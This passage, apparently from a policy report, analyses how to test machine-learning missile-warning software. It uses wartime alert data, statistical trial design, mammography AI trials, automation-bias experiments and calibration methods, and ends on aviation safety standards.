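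In June 2026, Israel's military said a recent hostile aircraft alert was a "false identification", according to Dawn's *Israeli army says recent hostile aircraft alert was ‘false identification’* (2026). Unlike the phone errors, this one seems to have begun with a misreading of sensor data, though the military didn't say so in its brief statement.

### Ukraine's low threshold

Ukraine had issued 74,768 air raid alerts by early 2026, according to Texty's *Four years of full-scale war in five graphs* (2026). Many were not caused by ballistic missiles. In 2025, Russia fired about 2,400 missiles of all types and more than 100,000 drones, and Ukraine issued at least 19,033 alerts (UNN's *How long did the air raid alert last*). Sources disagree even on the number of launches. Texty calls the 91 ballistic launches of January 2026 a record for the war, but Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political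 foundation, counted 106 in November 2025.

Ukraine also issues alerts before anyone has fired. When a Russian MiG-31K takes off, the whole country goes on alert because the plane can carry the Kinzhal, a fast missile with a range of up to 2,000 kilometers. The air force often doesn't know whether the plane is armed. "We have no right to take risks here," its spokesman said in Ukrinform's *No right to take risks*. Ukraine issued three such alerts in January 2025, and no strike followed any of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian MiG-31K carrying Kinzhal missiles absent from Ukrainian skies for three weeks* (2025). A plane did take off each time, so whether these were false alarms depends on whether the alert is meant to report a takeoff or predict a strike.

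President Zelensky accused Russia of keeping these planes in the air for hours to damage Ukraine's economy and spread panic. An enemy who knows that a warning system has a low threshold can easily set off false alarms. That would be a much more serious problem if nuclear forces prepared for launch in response.

A low threshold can still save lives. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) compares the movements of 17 million mobile devices before and after more than 3,000 alerts in 2022. People moved quickly to shelter, which prevented an estimated 35 to 45 percent of casualties. But the response weakened over the months, especially where people had spent a long time under alert. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they might have avoided another 8 to 15 percent of the casualties in the later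 period.

Civilians' response to alerts faded even among those who received more accurate ones, so Van Dijcke and colleagues think fatigue is a more likely cause than people learning to ignore false alarms. If they are right, cutting the false alarm rate would not fully restore the response. Military crews may tire of alarms more slowly because they have training and orders that civilians lack.

### What AI contributed

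The accounts of American warning in 2020 and 2024 don't mention AI. The 2026 war might be different, because FORGE, which its maker says includes machine learning, was already in service. If the software processed Iranian launches, this could be the first war in which learned models helped American crews detect missiles. Nobody has published evidence that they did, or any error rates. The Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 was conventional automation. Israel's Lavender system, which Messmer cites for its reportedly high error rate, identifies targets to attack and has no role in missile warning.

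The only learned model with public error rates comes from a research project that forecasts Ukrainian air alerts. In *Predictive Analytics of Air Alerts in the Russian-Ukrainian War*, Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2024) trained a separate model for each of four regions on data up to July 2024 and tested each on the following four months. For each minute, the model predicted whether the region would be under alert five minutes later, using the time, the date and the current alerts in selected regions, but no sensor data. Alerts already under way probably make the task easier.

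The results are useful here because the base rates differ so much. The false alarm rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Region | Share of minutes with an alert | False alarms per alert-free minute | Alert minutes missed | Predicted alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lviv | 1.4 percent | 0.2 percent | 39 percent | 81 percent |
| Vinnytsia | 9 percent | 0.5 percent | 28 percent | 93 percent |
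| Kyiv | 19 percent | 0.7 percent | 31 percent | 96 percent |
| Kharkiv | 55 percent | 4 percent | 22 percent | 96 percent |

Kharkiv's model raised false alarms about 20 times as often as Lviv's, yet a larger share of its predicted alerts were right, because Kharkiv was under alert more than half the time. At Lviv's base rate, a model with Kharkiv's error rates would be right in only about 22 percent of the alerts it predicted. Even Lviv was under alert for about 20 minutes a day. Nuclear attacks are far rarer, so a warning system that seems trustworthy in a conventional war could be nearly useless for nuclear warning with the same error rates.

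### How far the record carries over

Some of this evidence probably applies to nuclear warning, because a rocket motor looks much the same in infrared whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional, and regional and strategic warning share satellites and a ground station. Albon notes that the Defense Support Program satellites that watched for a Soviet attack also watched for Scuds in 1991. Short-range missiles may even be harder to detect, since an intercontinental missile has a much larger motor. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyzes generally treats the Scud B as the faintest regional missile the satellites need to detect.

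There have been enough launches to provide useful evidence. If satellites detected all of the roughly 1,900 Iranian missiles, the rule of three would put the miss rate below about 1 in 630. But the missiles came in groups, and Israel National News reports an estimate of more than 396 waves of attacks on Israel in 2026. If each wave counts as one trial, a perfect record in that war would only put the miss rate below about 1 in 130. That is still much better evidence than any simulation of a barrage.

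The case against relying on these wars is strongest for false alarms. At the Gulf War's rate, there would be about 500 a year. The strategic system would presumably raise far fewer, because its threshold is higher than the one for regional warnings. According to Hayes, the warning center even gives regional commanders a "worst case" account of each event. The regional rate therefore can't be used to estimate the strategic one.

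The sensors also worked in easier conditions than they would face in a nuclear war. Whiting acknowledged that Iran hit key radars in 2026 (Novelly 2026, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’*), but no nuclear explosions disturbed the atmosphere. Crews often expected an attack and knew where it would come from. None of these wars involved missiles launched from a hidden submarine near the American coast.

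Conventional wars also provide no examples of nuclear attacks from which software could learn to tell them from conventional ones. Israel Hayom reported that about 72 percent of the missiles Iran fired at Israel in 2026 carried cluster warheads, but the heat of a rocket motor doesn't reveal what the missile carries. Messmer thinks a system trained on data from other crises would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. A model trained on these wars could learn that a launch toward a defended country nearly always means an attack. That was true in Israel in June 2025 but would be a dangerous assumption in peacetime, when most launches are tests.

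Conventional missile wars provide good evidence about detecting plumes and handling many missiles at once. They provide much weaker evidence about how often a strategic system would raise a false alarm, and almost none about whether it could recognize a nuclear attack.

The United States could learn more by replaying its satellite recordings of the 2024 and 2026 attacks through the strategic warning system, using that system's thresholds. Evaluators would need an independent list of launches, compiled from radar tracks, debris and impact sites. For each launch, they would record when the satellite detected it, when a usable warning reached commanders and whether the software correctly identified the missile type and target. They would also count how often the system reported a bomb, a fire or a regional missile as an attack on North America. Running the old and new software on the same recordings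 would show whether machine learning had reduced false alarms or missed detections, at least in a conventional war.

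## Comparing AI with older systems and human analysts

Replaying recorded attacks through the old and new software would show where the two differ, but evaluators would still have to decide what counts as an improvement. That is hard because the fair baseline is today's software and crew together, and their error rates are secret.

Suppose the old software raises 100 false alarms a year and the crew rejects 99 of them. New software raises only 20, but the crew trusts it more and rejects 18. The software raises a fifth as many false alarms, but the number that get past the crew doubles from one to two. It is unclear from public accounts of the Pentagon's 2026 request for bids whether the "existing systems" that bidders must beat include the crews.

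Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to comparing the systems. Evaluators with security clearances could run both and publish only the difference in their error rates, or whether the new system passed. Outsiders would know, for example, that the error rate had halved, but not whether it had fallen from 1 in 10 or from 1 in 10,000.

### Judging the same events

In a paired trial, both systems judge the same events. Suppose evaluators replay 1,000 confirmed launches through each, with these invented results:

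| | New system detects | New system misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Old system detects** | 950 | 5 |
| **Old system misses** | 10 | 35 |

In a trial of 1,000 launches, the new system detects 960 and the old one 955. They agree on 985 launches, which add equally to both scores, so McNemar's test compares the systems using only the other 15, of which the new system detects 10 and the old one 5. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 15 tosses split at least as unevenly as 10 to 5 about 30 percent of the time. The trial therefore doesn't show that the new system is better.

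A buyer may only need to know that the new system isn't much worse, perhaps because it is faster. A *non-inferiority margin* is the largest loss of performance the buyer will accept, and the buyer has to choose it before the trial. With a margin of one percentage point, the calculation is:

difference = (10 − 5)/1,000 = 0.5 points

standard error ≈ √(10 + 5)/1,000 ≈ 0.4 points

The 95 percent range for the difference therefore runs from about 0.3 points worse to 1.3 points better. Its lower end is within the margin, so the new system passes. If the systems had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 launches each, the range would have been 1.3 points worse to 2.3 points better, and the new system would have failed. With the same proportions of hits and misses, it needs about 260 launches to pass in a paired trial, compared with about 1,400 for each system in an unpaired one.

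The margin by which an AI system may do worse and still pass matters as much as the test result. A margin of one percentage point is a modest loss if the old system misses 4.5 percent of launches, but if it missed only 0.1 percent, the same margin would let misses rise elevenfold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared AI with human readers on 115,973 screening cases, using a margin of five points. The AI met the margin for false alarms even though it flagged 6.5 percent of women for further tests, compared with 5.5 percent for the first human reader. That may be acceptable in a clinic, but a five-point margin applied to 78,000 candidate missile tracks a year would allow 3,900 more false alarms.

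Small losses can also add up if developers compare each update only with the version before it. Ten updates that each lose just under one point could together lose nearly ten. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping the original system and comparing every version with it as well.

Paired trials are much less useful for the rarest errors. Even if the new system raised no serious false alarms, the old system would have to raise six before the difference was significant at the usual 5 percent level. At one serious false alarm a year, that would take six years. If only a third of those alarms start with misread sensor data, roughly as the historical list suggests, it would take about 18. That is far shorter than the 3,000 years needed to prove a rate below one in 1,000 years, but it would show only that the new system raises fewer serious false alarms than the old one.

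Crew members will remember events they have already judged, so evaluators would have to assign some crews at random to the old software and others to the new.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening is a good model because the condition is rare, the readers are human and both errors are harmful. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI software scored each scan and sent it to one radiologist if the risk was low or intermediate, or to two if it was high. The radiologists could also see the software's findings. The trial therefore compared two whole procedures, both of which included radiologists.

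Radiologists working with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent in the control group. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening*.

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are missed at one screening and diagnosed before the next, or within two years of the last one. The trial allowed the AI group's rate to be up to 20 percent higher. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates imply about 82 and 93 cancers, so the 95 percent range for the difference is roughly 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more with AI. The AI procedure passed narrowly, because the range was wide with only about 175 interval cancers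 among 106,000 women. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found more cancers with AI, 6.1 per 1,000 instead of 5.1, but the difference was not statistically significant at that stage, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine.

The gap between the detection percentages, 80.5 with AI and 73.8 without, may also overstate how many dangerous misses AI prevented. The published figures imply that the trial found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and about 6.7 in the control group, including interval cancers. Random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal, so some of the extra cancers that AI helped find would probably not have surfaced within two years without it.

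The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* made a paired comparison of AI and radiologists on 249,402 past screenings. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that it would catch the same share of cancers as the first radiologist to read each scan. The AI caught 1,292 cancers and the first readers 1,291, but not all the same ones. The AI caught 86 fewer of the cancers that the screening program had found and 87 more of those it had missed. Two systems with the same detection rate can therefore miss different cases, and a buyer who saw only the totals would not know that using both might catch more.

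### Trials without confirmed attacks

Missile warning lacks confirmed positive cases. The Swedish trial had about 775 cancers, or roughly 1 for every 137 women. At the 1 in 1,000 annual chance of attack used in the earlier peacetime example, 775 real attacks would take about 775,000 years to occur.

Medical researchers can also build a test set with extra positive cases. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used 13,896 examinations, of which 1,254, or 9 percent, were confirmed cancers. With the AI's threshold set to match the first reader's false alarm rate, the AI detected 68.3 percent of the cancers and the reader detected 68.6 percent. Missile warning evaluators have recordings of thousands of launches, so they could copy this design for launches, but not for nuclear attacks, because every positive case would come from a simulator or a conventional war.

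Cancer screening also differs from missile warning because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, and a biopsy can confirm it. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* used biopsy results and up to two years of follow-up to show that first readers caught only 63.7 percent of cancers. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for how reliably a NORAD crew would recognize a nuclear attack.

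The military also could not randomly assign real warnings to experimental software. A hospital can test a new method on half its scans because an error affects one patient, but an error in missile warning could affect many more people. Randomized trials of crews would therefore have to use exercises.

### When the machine's advice is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer. No public experiment seems to have tested it in missile warning crews. The closest recent study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

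Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

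In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer after about 8 percent of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with about 18 percent for the public. These figures adjust for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Kahn and her coauthors suggest that military training may help, though they acknowledge they can't prove it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure seems doubtful, because the number of trials suggests that many of these "rejections" came from people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change.

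The cadets' response to the testing label is more worrying for missile warning. Across AI and human advisers, they changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was labeled well tested and 4.6 percent when it wasn't. The label had no connection with whether the advice was right in this experiment, though Kahn and colleagues read the result as good calibration because people should trust well-tested systems more. A crew told that its software has passed validation might likewise question it less in conditions that the validation didn't cover.

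About half the advice in the experiment was wrong, whereas missile warning software might be right for months at a time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In missile warning, that error would be a missed detection.

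These rates don't carry over to a warning center, but they help show how much a human check might help there. Suppose a crew accepts 8 percent of the software's false alarms and 90 percent of its correct alarms. The crew's acceptance of an alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by about 11, compared with 990 for confirmation by the illustrative radar. If the crew accepts 18 percent of false alarms, the factor falls to 5. On these assumptions, human review of the software's answer is useful but a weak substitute for a second sensor.

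The check could be stronger if a warning crew recorded its own judgment before seeing the software's. That would keep the two judgments more independent, though it could take a few seconds longer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar approach in the ScreenTrustCAD screening study. Radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's result, and any scan that the AI scored above a set level then went to a group discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it.

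### The report about a Chinese ship

The false report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 came from intelligence analysis, not missile warning, but it shows how an AI error can get past the people who are supposed to check it. CNN first reported the incident on September 18, 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, reports that during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft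 were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately comment. Accounts differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst, but Schuler and The Straits Times say officials found it, which fits better with an analyst having produced the report.

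Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error happened under direct human supervision, which is a fair point against the idea that a human in the loop is enough. The analyst saw the chatbot's answer and passed it on, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence. But people also stopped the operation by going back to the evidence. A warning crew can do that only if it still has the raw sensor data and time to examine it.

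The case provides no error rate, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were correct, and it doesn't show that AI is worse than analysts working alone. A paired test would give the same cargo records to analysts with and without the chatbot and count those that only one group got wrong.

### What human context is worth

The strongest argument for keeping people in missile warning is that they have information a detector doesn't use. A crew may know that a rival has announced a test, that a satellite was faulty yesterday or that relations are calm. Petrov in 1983 and the crews of June 1980 rejected false alarms partly because the reported attacks made no sense.

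These rescues are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come without a count of the times people made things worse. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. The crew also had context, since they were in a tense region and expected an attack.

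Context shapes a crew's prior odds of an attack, which helps them dismiss a false alarm in peacetime but makes them more willing to accept one in a crisis. People may therefore be most reliable as a check when the danger of a mistaken launch is lowest.

Some of the human advantage may also come from information rather than judgment. If a crew does better because it has a list of announced tests, developers can give the software that list. It is much harder to give software a general sense of whether an attack is politically plausible, and the ship report shows the danger of letting a chatbot draw such conclusions from mixed sources. For now, there is a good case for keeping crews as a separate check with their own view of the sensor data, but a much weaker one for assuming they will catch whatever the software gets wrong.

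Two trials could narrow the dispute. In the first, evaluators would replay the same launches and harmless events through the old and new software, with both set to the same false alarm rate, and publish how often each was right when they disagreed. In the second, they would randomly assign crews to work with the old software, with the new software, or with the new software only after recording their own judgment. The exercises would include false alarms, simulated attacks that the software misses, and background information that is sometimes misleading. To distinguish a group that accepts 8 percent of false alarms as real from one that accepts 18 percent, each group would have to judge about 180 false alarms, and more if members of the same crew tend to make the same mistakes.

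## Confidence scores and the crews who read them

What the software shows with each alert affects whether a crew catches its mistakes. In its 2026 request for bids, the Pentagon asks for alerts with confidence scores. A score of 99 percent means a 99 percent chance that the alert is right only if the model is calibrated and its developers assumed the right base rate, but a crew could easily read it that way regardless.

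### Measuring calibration

A model is *calibrated* if the events it scores at 70 percent are real 70 percent of the time, and so on for other scores. To check this, testers sort events into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of events that were real. A *reliability diagram* plots that share against the average score. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores were too high. The table gives invented results for 10,000 events.

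| Score range | Events | Average score | Share that were real | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20 percent | 9,000 | 1 percent | 1 percent | 0 points |
| 20–40 percent | 400 | 30 percent | 25 percent | 5 points |
| 40–60 percent | 200 | 50 percent | 40 percent | 10 points |
| 60–80 percent | 200 | 70 percent | 60 percent | 10 points |
| 80–100 percent | 200 | 95 percent | 80 percent | 15 points |

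*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes *expected calibration error* as the conventional measure. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of events in each bin. Here it is only 0.9 points, even though the events most likely to trigger a warning had an average score of 95 percent and were real only 80 percent of the time. Those events have little effect on the average because 90 percent of all events are in the bottom bin.

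An adaptive version of the measure puts the same number of events in each bin. With 15 bins and 78,000 candidate tracks a year, each bin would hold 5,200 tracks. All 65 or so real launches would probably land in the top bin with more than 5,000 false tracks, so the result would be of little use for judging the highest scores.

Near 0 or 100 percent, a small gap between the model's score and the true probability can also be a large error in the odds. If a model gives harmless-looking events a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack and the true chance is 1 in a million, the gap is about 0.1 percentage points, but the model overstates the odds a thousandfold. Now suppose 200 events score 99.9 percent and all of them are real. By the rule of three, the true share could be as low as 98.5 percent, which means odds of 66 to 1 instead of 999 to 1.

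A calibrated model can also be useless. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, point out that the easiest way to calibrate a classifier is to give every case the same score, equal to the overall frequency. In the earlier peacetime example, a model calibrated this way would give every event a 1 in 3 million chance of being an attack, including a real attack. They therefore rank methods by the Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, which also gets worse if a model loses its ability to tell cases apart. They prefer it to the logarithmic score partly because the logarithmic score can be infinite. For missile warning, however, an infinite penalty seems appropriate when a model gives a real attack a probability of zero.

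### Correcting for the base rate

Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of launches and non-launches, and it scores an event at 99.9 percent. Those are odds of 999 to 1. The training data had even odds, so the evidence must account for the whole figure, and the likelihood ratio is 999. If 1 event in a million is an attack, and the score separates attacks from everything else, then:

corrected odds = 999 × (1/999,999) ≈ 1/1,000

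The corrected probability is about 0.1 percent. If the training data had a different mix, developers would first divide the score's odds by the odds in that data.

| Raw score | Likelihood ratio | Corrected, 1 attack in a million events | Corrected, crisis week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 percent | 99 | 0.01 percent | 2 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 999 | 0.1 percent | 15 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 9,999 | 1 percent | 63 percent |
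| 99.9999 percent | 999,999 | 50 percent | 99 percent |

The last column uses the crisis week from earlier, in which about 1 event in 5,800 was an attack. Scores of 99.9 and 99.99 percent look nearly the same on a screen, but in that week they correspond to a 15 and a 63 percent chance that the event is an attack.

Testers can check some of these likelihood ratios but not others. Suppose half of all launches score in the model's top band. If the likelihood ratio for that band is 1,000, about 39 of the year's 78,000 false tracks should also score there, enough for testers to count. If the ratio is a million, they would wait about 26 years to see one false track in that band.

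The table also overstates the chance of an attack if the model only recognizes launches. Sodders reported some 1,200 false tracks for every real event, so a million events would include about 830 real launches. If one of those is an attack, a crew certain it was looking at a launch should still put the chance of an attack at only about 0.12 percent. A higher estimate would require other evidence, such as the number of missiles and where they are heading. The correction is also wrong if the non-launches in the training data were easier or harder to recognize than those in daily service.

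### What the technical fixes guarantee

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence after training. Developers divide the raw number the network produces for each class by a constant, *T*, before converting these numbers into probabilities. They choose the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out examples. With two classes, this divides the logarithm of the odds by *T*. If *T* is 1.5, a score of 99.9 percent becomes 99 percent, and the implied likelihood ratio falls from about 1,000 to about 100. A modest error in *T* therefore has a large effect on the likelihood ratio at extreme scores, where there are few examples to check it against.

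Temperature scaling can't correct the base rate, because it only divides the logarithm of the odds, and the correction requires adding a constant. Platt scaling, an older method, can do both. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of such methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. In 13 two-class image experiments, Platt scaling on the log odds outperformed other methods in more than 80 percent of its comparisons, while the uncorrected scores did so in fewer than 20 percent of theirs. In 832 experiments with older models that work from tables of features, no method was consistently better than leaving the scores alone, though some clearly helped with newer models of that type. Northrop Grumman's filter, which scores tracks on features such as speed and altitude, is probably closer to the table-based models.

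Methods that sort scores into bins did well on expected calibration error in these experiments but made the predictions worse overall. A contract that limited only that error could therefore reward a worse detector.

None of this protects against distribution shift. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a recalibrated model can still be confidently wrong on data that differ from the held-out examples, although recalibration helps on data like them.

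Some researchers consider ensembles the best method for handling inputs that differ from the training data. Developers train several networks separately and average their scores, and disagreement among the networks suggests an unfamiliar input. The performance of ensembles tends to decline more gradually than that of other methods as conditions worsen, but this isn't guaranteed, and an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same mistake, so a crew shouldn't treat agreement among five of them as five independent confirmations.

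Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels instead of a score, with a mathematical guarantee of how often the set will contain the true label. For 99 percent coverage, developers measure how badly the model scored the true label in past examples and set a cutoff that only about 1 percent of those examples exceed. For each new event, the software keeps every label within the cutoff, which could be "attack", "harmless" or both. The set will contain the true label at least 99 percent of the time, however poor the model, as long as past and new events are statistically interchangeable.

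Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the guarantee is an average over all events, which makes it nearly worthless on its own for missile warning. If 1 event in a million is an attack, software that labeled every event "harmless" would exceed 99 percent coverage. Developers can calibrate each class separately, but they then need at least 99 examples of each for a useful 99 percent guarantee. Foreign launches would supply 99 examples in about 18 months, but developers have no real nuclear attacks to use, and simulated ones may not be interchangeable with real ones.

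Coverage of 99 percent also doesn't mean that an "attack" label is 99 percent likely to be right. If the software gave that label to 1 percent of 78,000 harmless tracks a year, it would produce 780 false attack labels.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far an event lies from the training data. Developers can set it to flag only 1 percent of familiar events, but they can't guarantee what share of unfamiliar ones it will catch. Some detectors are trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that these detectors work only as well as the examples represent the inputs the system later receives. A nuclear attack would be unfamiliar too, so letting the flag lower an alert's priority would be dangerous. It would be better to use the flag to direct the crew to the sensor data.

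### "High confidence" and "unambiguous"

American crews have traditionally passed confidence up the chain of command in words. In Marsh's 1985 account, NORAD's commander reported either high or low confidence to the president, and Marsh allowed about 30 seconds for that judgment. Confirmation by more than one family of sensors made confidence high. Conflicting data could make the choice difficult. If a satellite and a radar placed the same launch in different locations, the display might show two launches. Debris could also make four or five missiles look like 30.

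This rule describes the evidence, not the probability of an attack. With the illustrative sensors used earlier, a "high confidence" alarm, confirmed by both infrared and radar, is real about 1 time in 4 in peacetime and more than 99 times in 100 in the crisis week. A president who took the phrase to mean "almost certainly an attack" would be badly misled in peacetime. Hayes wonders how heads of state would react if they had to read and understand the 2011 instruction on missile warning, and the same question applies to "high confidence".

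The instruction sets an even higher standard for strategic warning, which must be "unambiguous". That standard leaves "little room for error". The instruction also refers to events that commanders have "assessed as YES". Hayes objects that real information is normally degraded.

More charitably, "unambiguous" could describe the message and not the evidence. "One satellite detection, no radar confirmation" is a clear report of weak evidence. But if crews think the event must be certain, they will be under pressure to turn a 63 percent chance into a yes or a no. Confidence scores would make that conflict harder to ignore, and the Pentagon would need to decide which reading it wants before displaying them.

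### Graded alarms and the cry-wolf effect

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many false ones. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on the effect with 256 participants. Each participant ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers that might be faulty while the participant also did arithmetic to order supplies. Depending on the group, between 10 and 90 percent of the alarms were true.

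In one experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second round, those whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time responded to about 16 percent of them, while those whose alarms were true 70 or 90 percent of the time responded to nearly all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent. Ignoring them was a sensible way to earn points, because a miss and a false alarm carried the same penalty.

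In the next experiment, 80 participants could check alarms against the underlying data, which were always correct. Each check took about eight seconds. Even when 90 percent of alarms were false, participants checked most of them and made the right decision 98 percent of the time. When 70 percent were true, they were right only 82 percent of the time, probably because they accepted more alarms without checking, which resembles automation bias. Checking also interrupted the other task. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, participants sent about 61 supply orders per round, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds changed little, but adding another task affected the results.

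Another possible remedy is to grade the alarms by likelihood. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, randomly assigned 44 students to three versions of the same plant alarm. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and each version gave 68 alerts. The students could not check the data.

| System | Alert | Share that were true | Alerts answered |
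| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no | Red | 43 percent | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88 percent | 16 of 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 29 percent | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88 percent | 16 of 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 50 percent | 12 of 18 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 18 percent | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with graded alarms, and fewest with four stages. But the improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, and the number of misses did not change significantly. The yellow alerts in the three-stage version explain why. About 15 of the 52 were true, and students ignored 40 without being able to tell which were true, so they probably missed 11 or 12 of the 30 faulty containers. That is a serious weakness for missile warning, where a miss could be catastrophic.

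The benefit may not require graded alarms. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, found that a four-stage alarm and a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold both helped people tell true alerts from false ones better than a lenient yes-or-no alarm did. People working with the stricter alarm also missed the fewest real problems, even though the alarm itself missed more. A detector with a lower missed-detection rate can therefore result in more misses overall if its false alarms lead people to ignore it.

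These numbers don't apply to warning crews, whose training and procedures require them to respond. The experiments also included no alarms that were true less than 10 percent of the time, while in the peacetime example only 1 alarm in 3,000 is true.

### What to show the crew

A corrected probability is the figure a president would most like to have, but it depends on a base rate that nobody knows. With the same sensor data and the same score of 99.9 percent, the chance of an attack rises from about 0.03 percent in the peacetime example, with 1 attack in 3 million events, to about 15 percent in the crisis week. If the software has already allowed for the crisis and commanders then allow for it again, they count it twice. In peacetime the probability would also nearly always be tiny, and crews might stop reading it.

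A likelihood ratio shows only how strongly the sensor evidence points to an attack, which testers can at least partly check, and leaves commanders to estimate the base rate. Its main danger is that a tired officer could read "1,000 times more likely under attack" as a 99.9 percent chance of attack. The alarm experiments didn't test whether people make that mistake with this kind of display.

Showing the evidence has more support. According to Hart and Goldwater, crews decided on June 3, 1980, that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the pattern didn't fit a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. A single probability would have hidden all three reasons. Access to the underlying data also nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues. But real sensor data are not always correct, and eight seconds would use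 about a quarter of the time Marsh allowed for stating high or low confidence.

The most defensible display would probably start with which sensors detected what, how many missiles they show and where those missiles are heading. A likelihood ratio could appear beside this information, rounded to a power of ten so that it doesn't look more precise than it is. Any probability should come with the base rate used to calculate it.

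An exercise could test this by randomly assigning crews to see a probability, a likelihood ratio or the sensor evidence alone. Each group would need to judge about 140 simulated attacks to distinguish a display with a 5 percent miss rate from one with a 15 percent miss rate. If 1 alarm in 10 were an attack, each group would have to judge about 1,400 alarms. Meanwhile, developers could give reviewers the number of real launches and false tracks in each band of scores, which would show how high a likelihood ratio the records can support.

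## Which assurance standard could apply

No public document seems to name the assurance standard that machine-learning software for missile warning must meet. The officials who approve it would probably borrow from industries that already approve software whose failure can kill people. Civil aviation and nuclear power have the most experience, and both accept that testing alone cannot prove a very low failure rate.

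### One failure in a billion flight hours

US rules for large aircraft require *catastrophic* failures, which would kill several people and usually destroy the plane, to be "extremely improbable". *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, defines this as not expected to happen during the whole service life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers usually take this to mean about one failure in a billion flight hours.

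According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit of one failure per billion flight hours comes from a target for accidents caused by faults in aircraft systems. These faults caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the aim was to bring that below one. About 100 different failures were assumed to be capable of causing a fatal accident, so each could occur at most once in a billion hours.

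Officials could derive a limit for missile warning in the same way. Suppose a government would tolerate one mistaken launch in a million years, and its leaders would launch in response to one in every 1,000 serious false alarms. It could then accept one serious false alarm in 1,000 years. If ten kinds of fault could each cause such an alarm, the limit for each kind would be one in 10,000 years. Aviation regulators started from a record of accidents, but there has been no accidental nuclear war, so the first two numbers would be little more than judgment.

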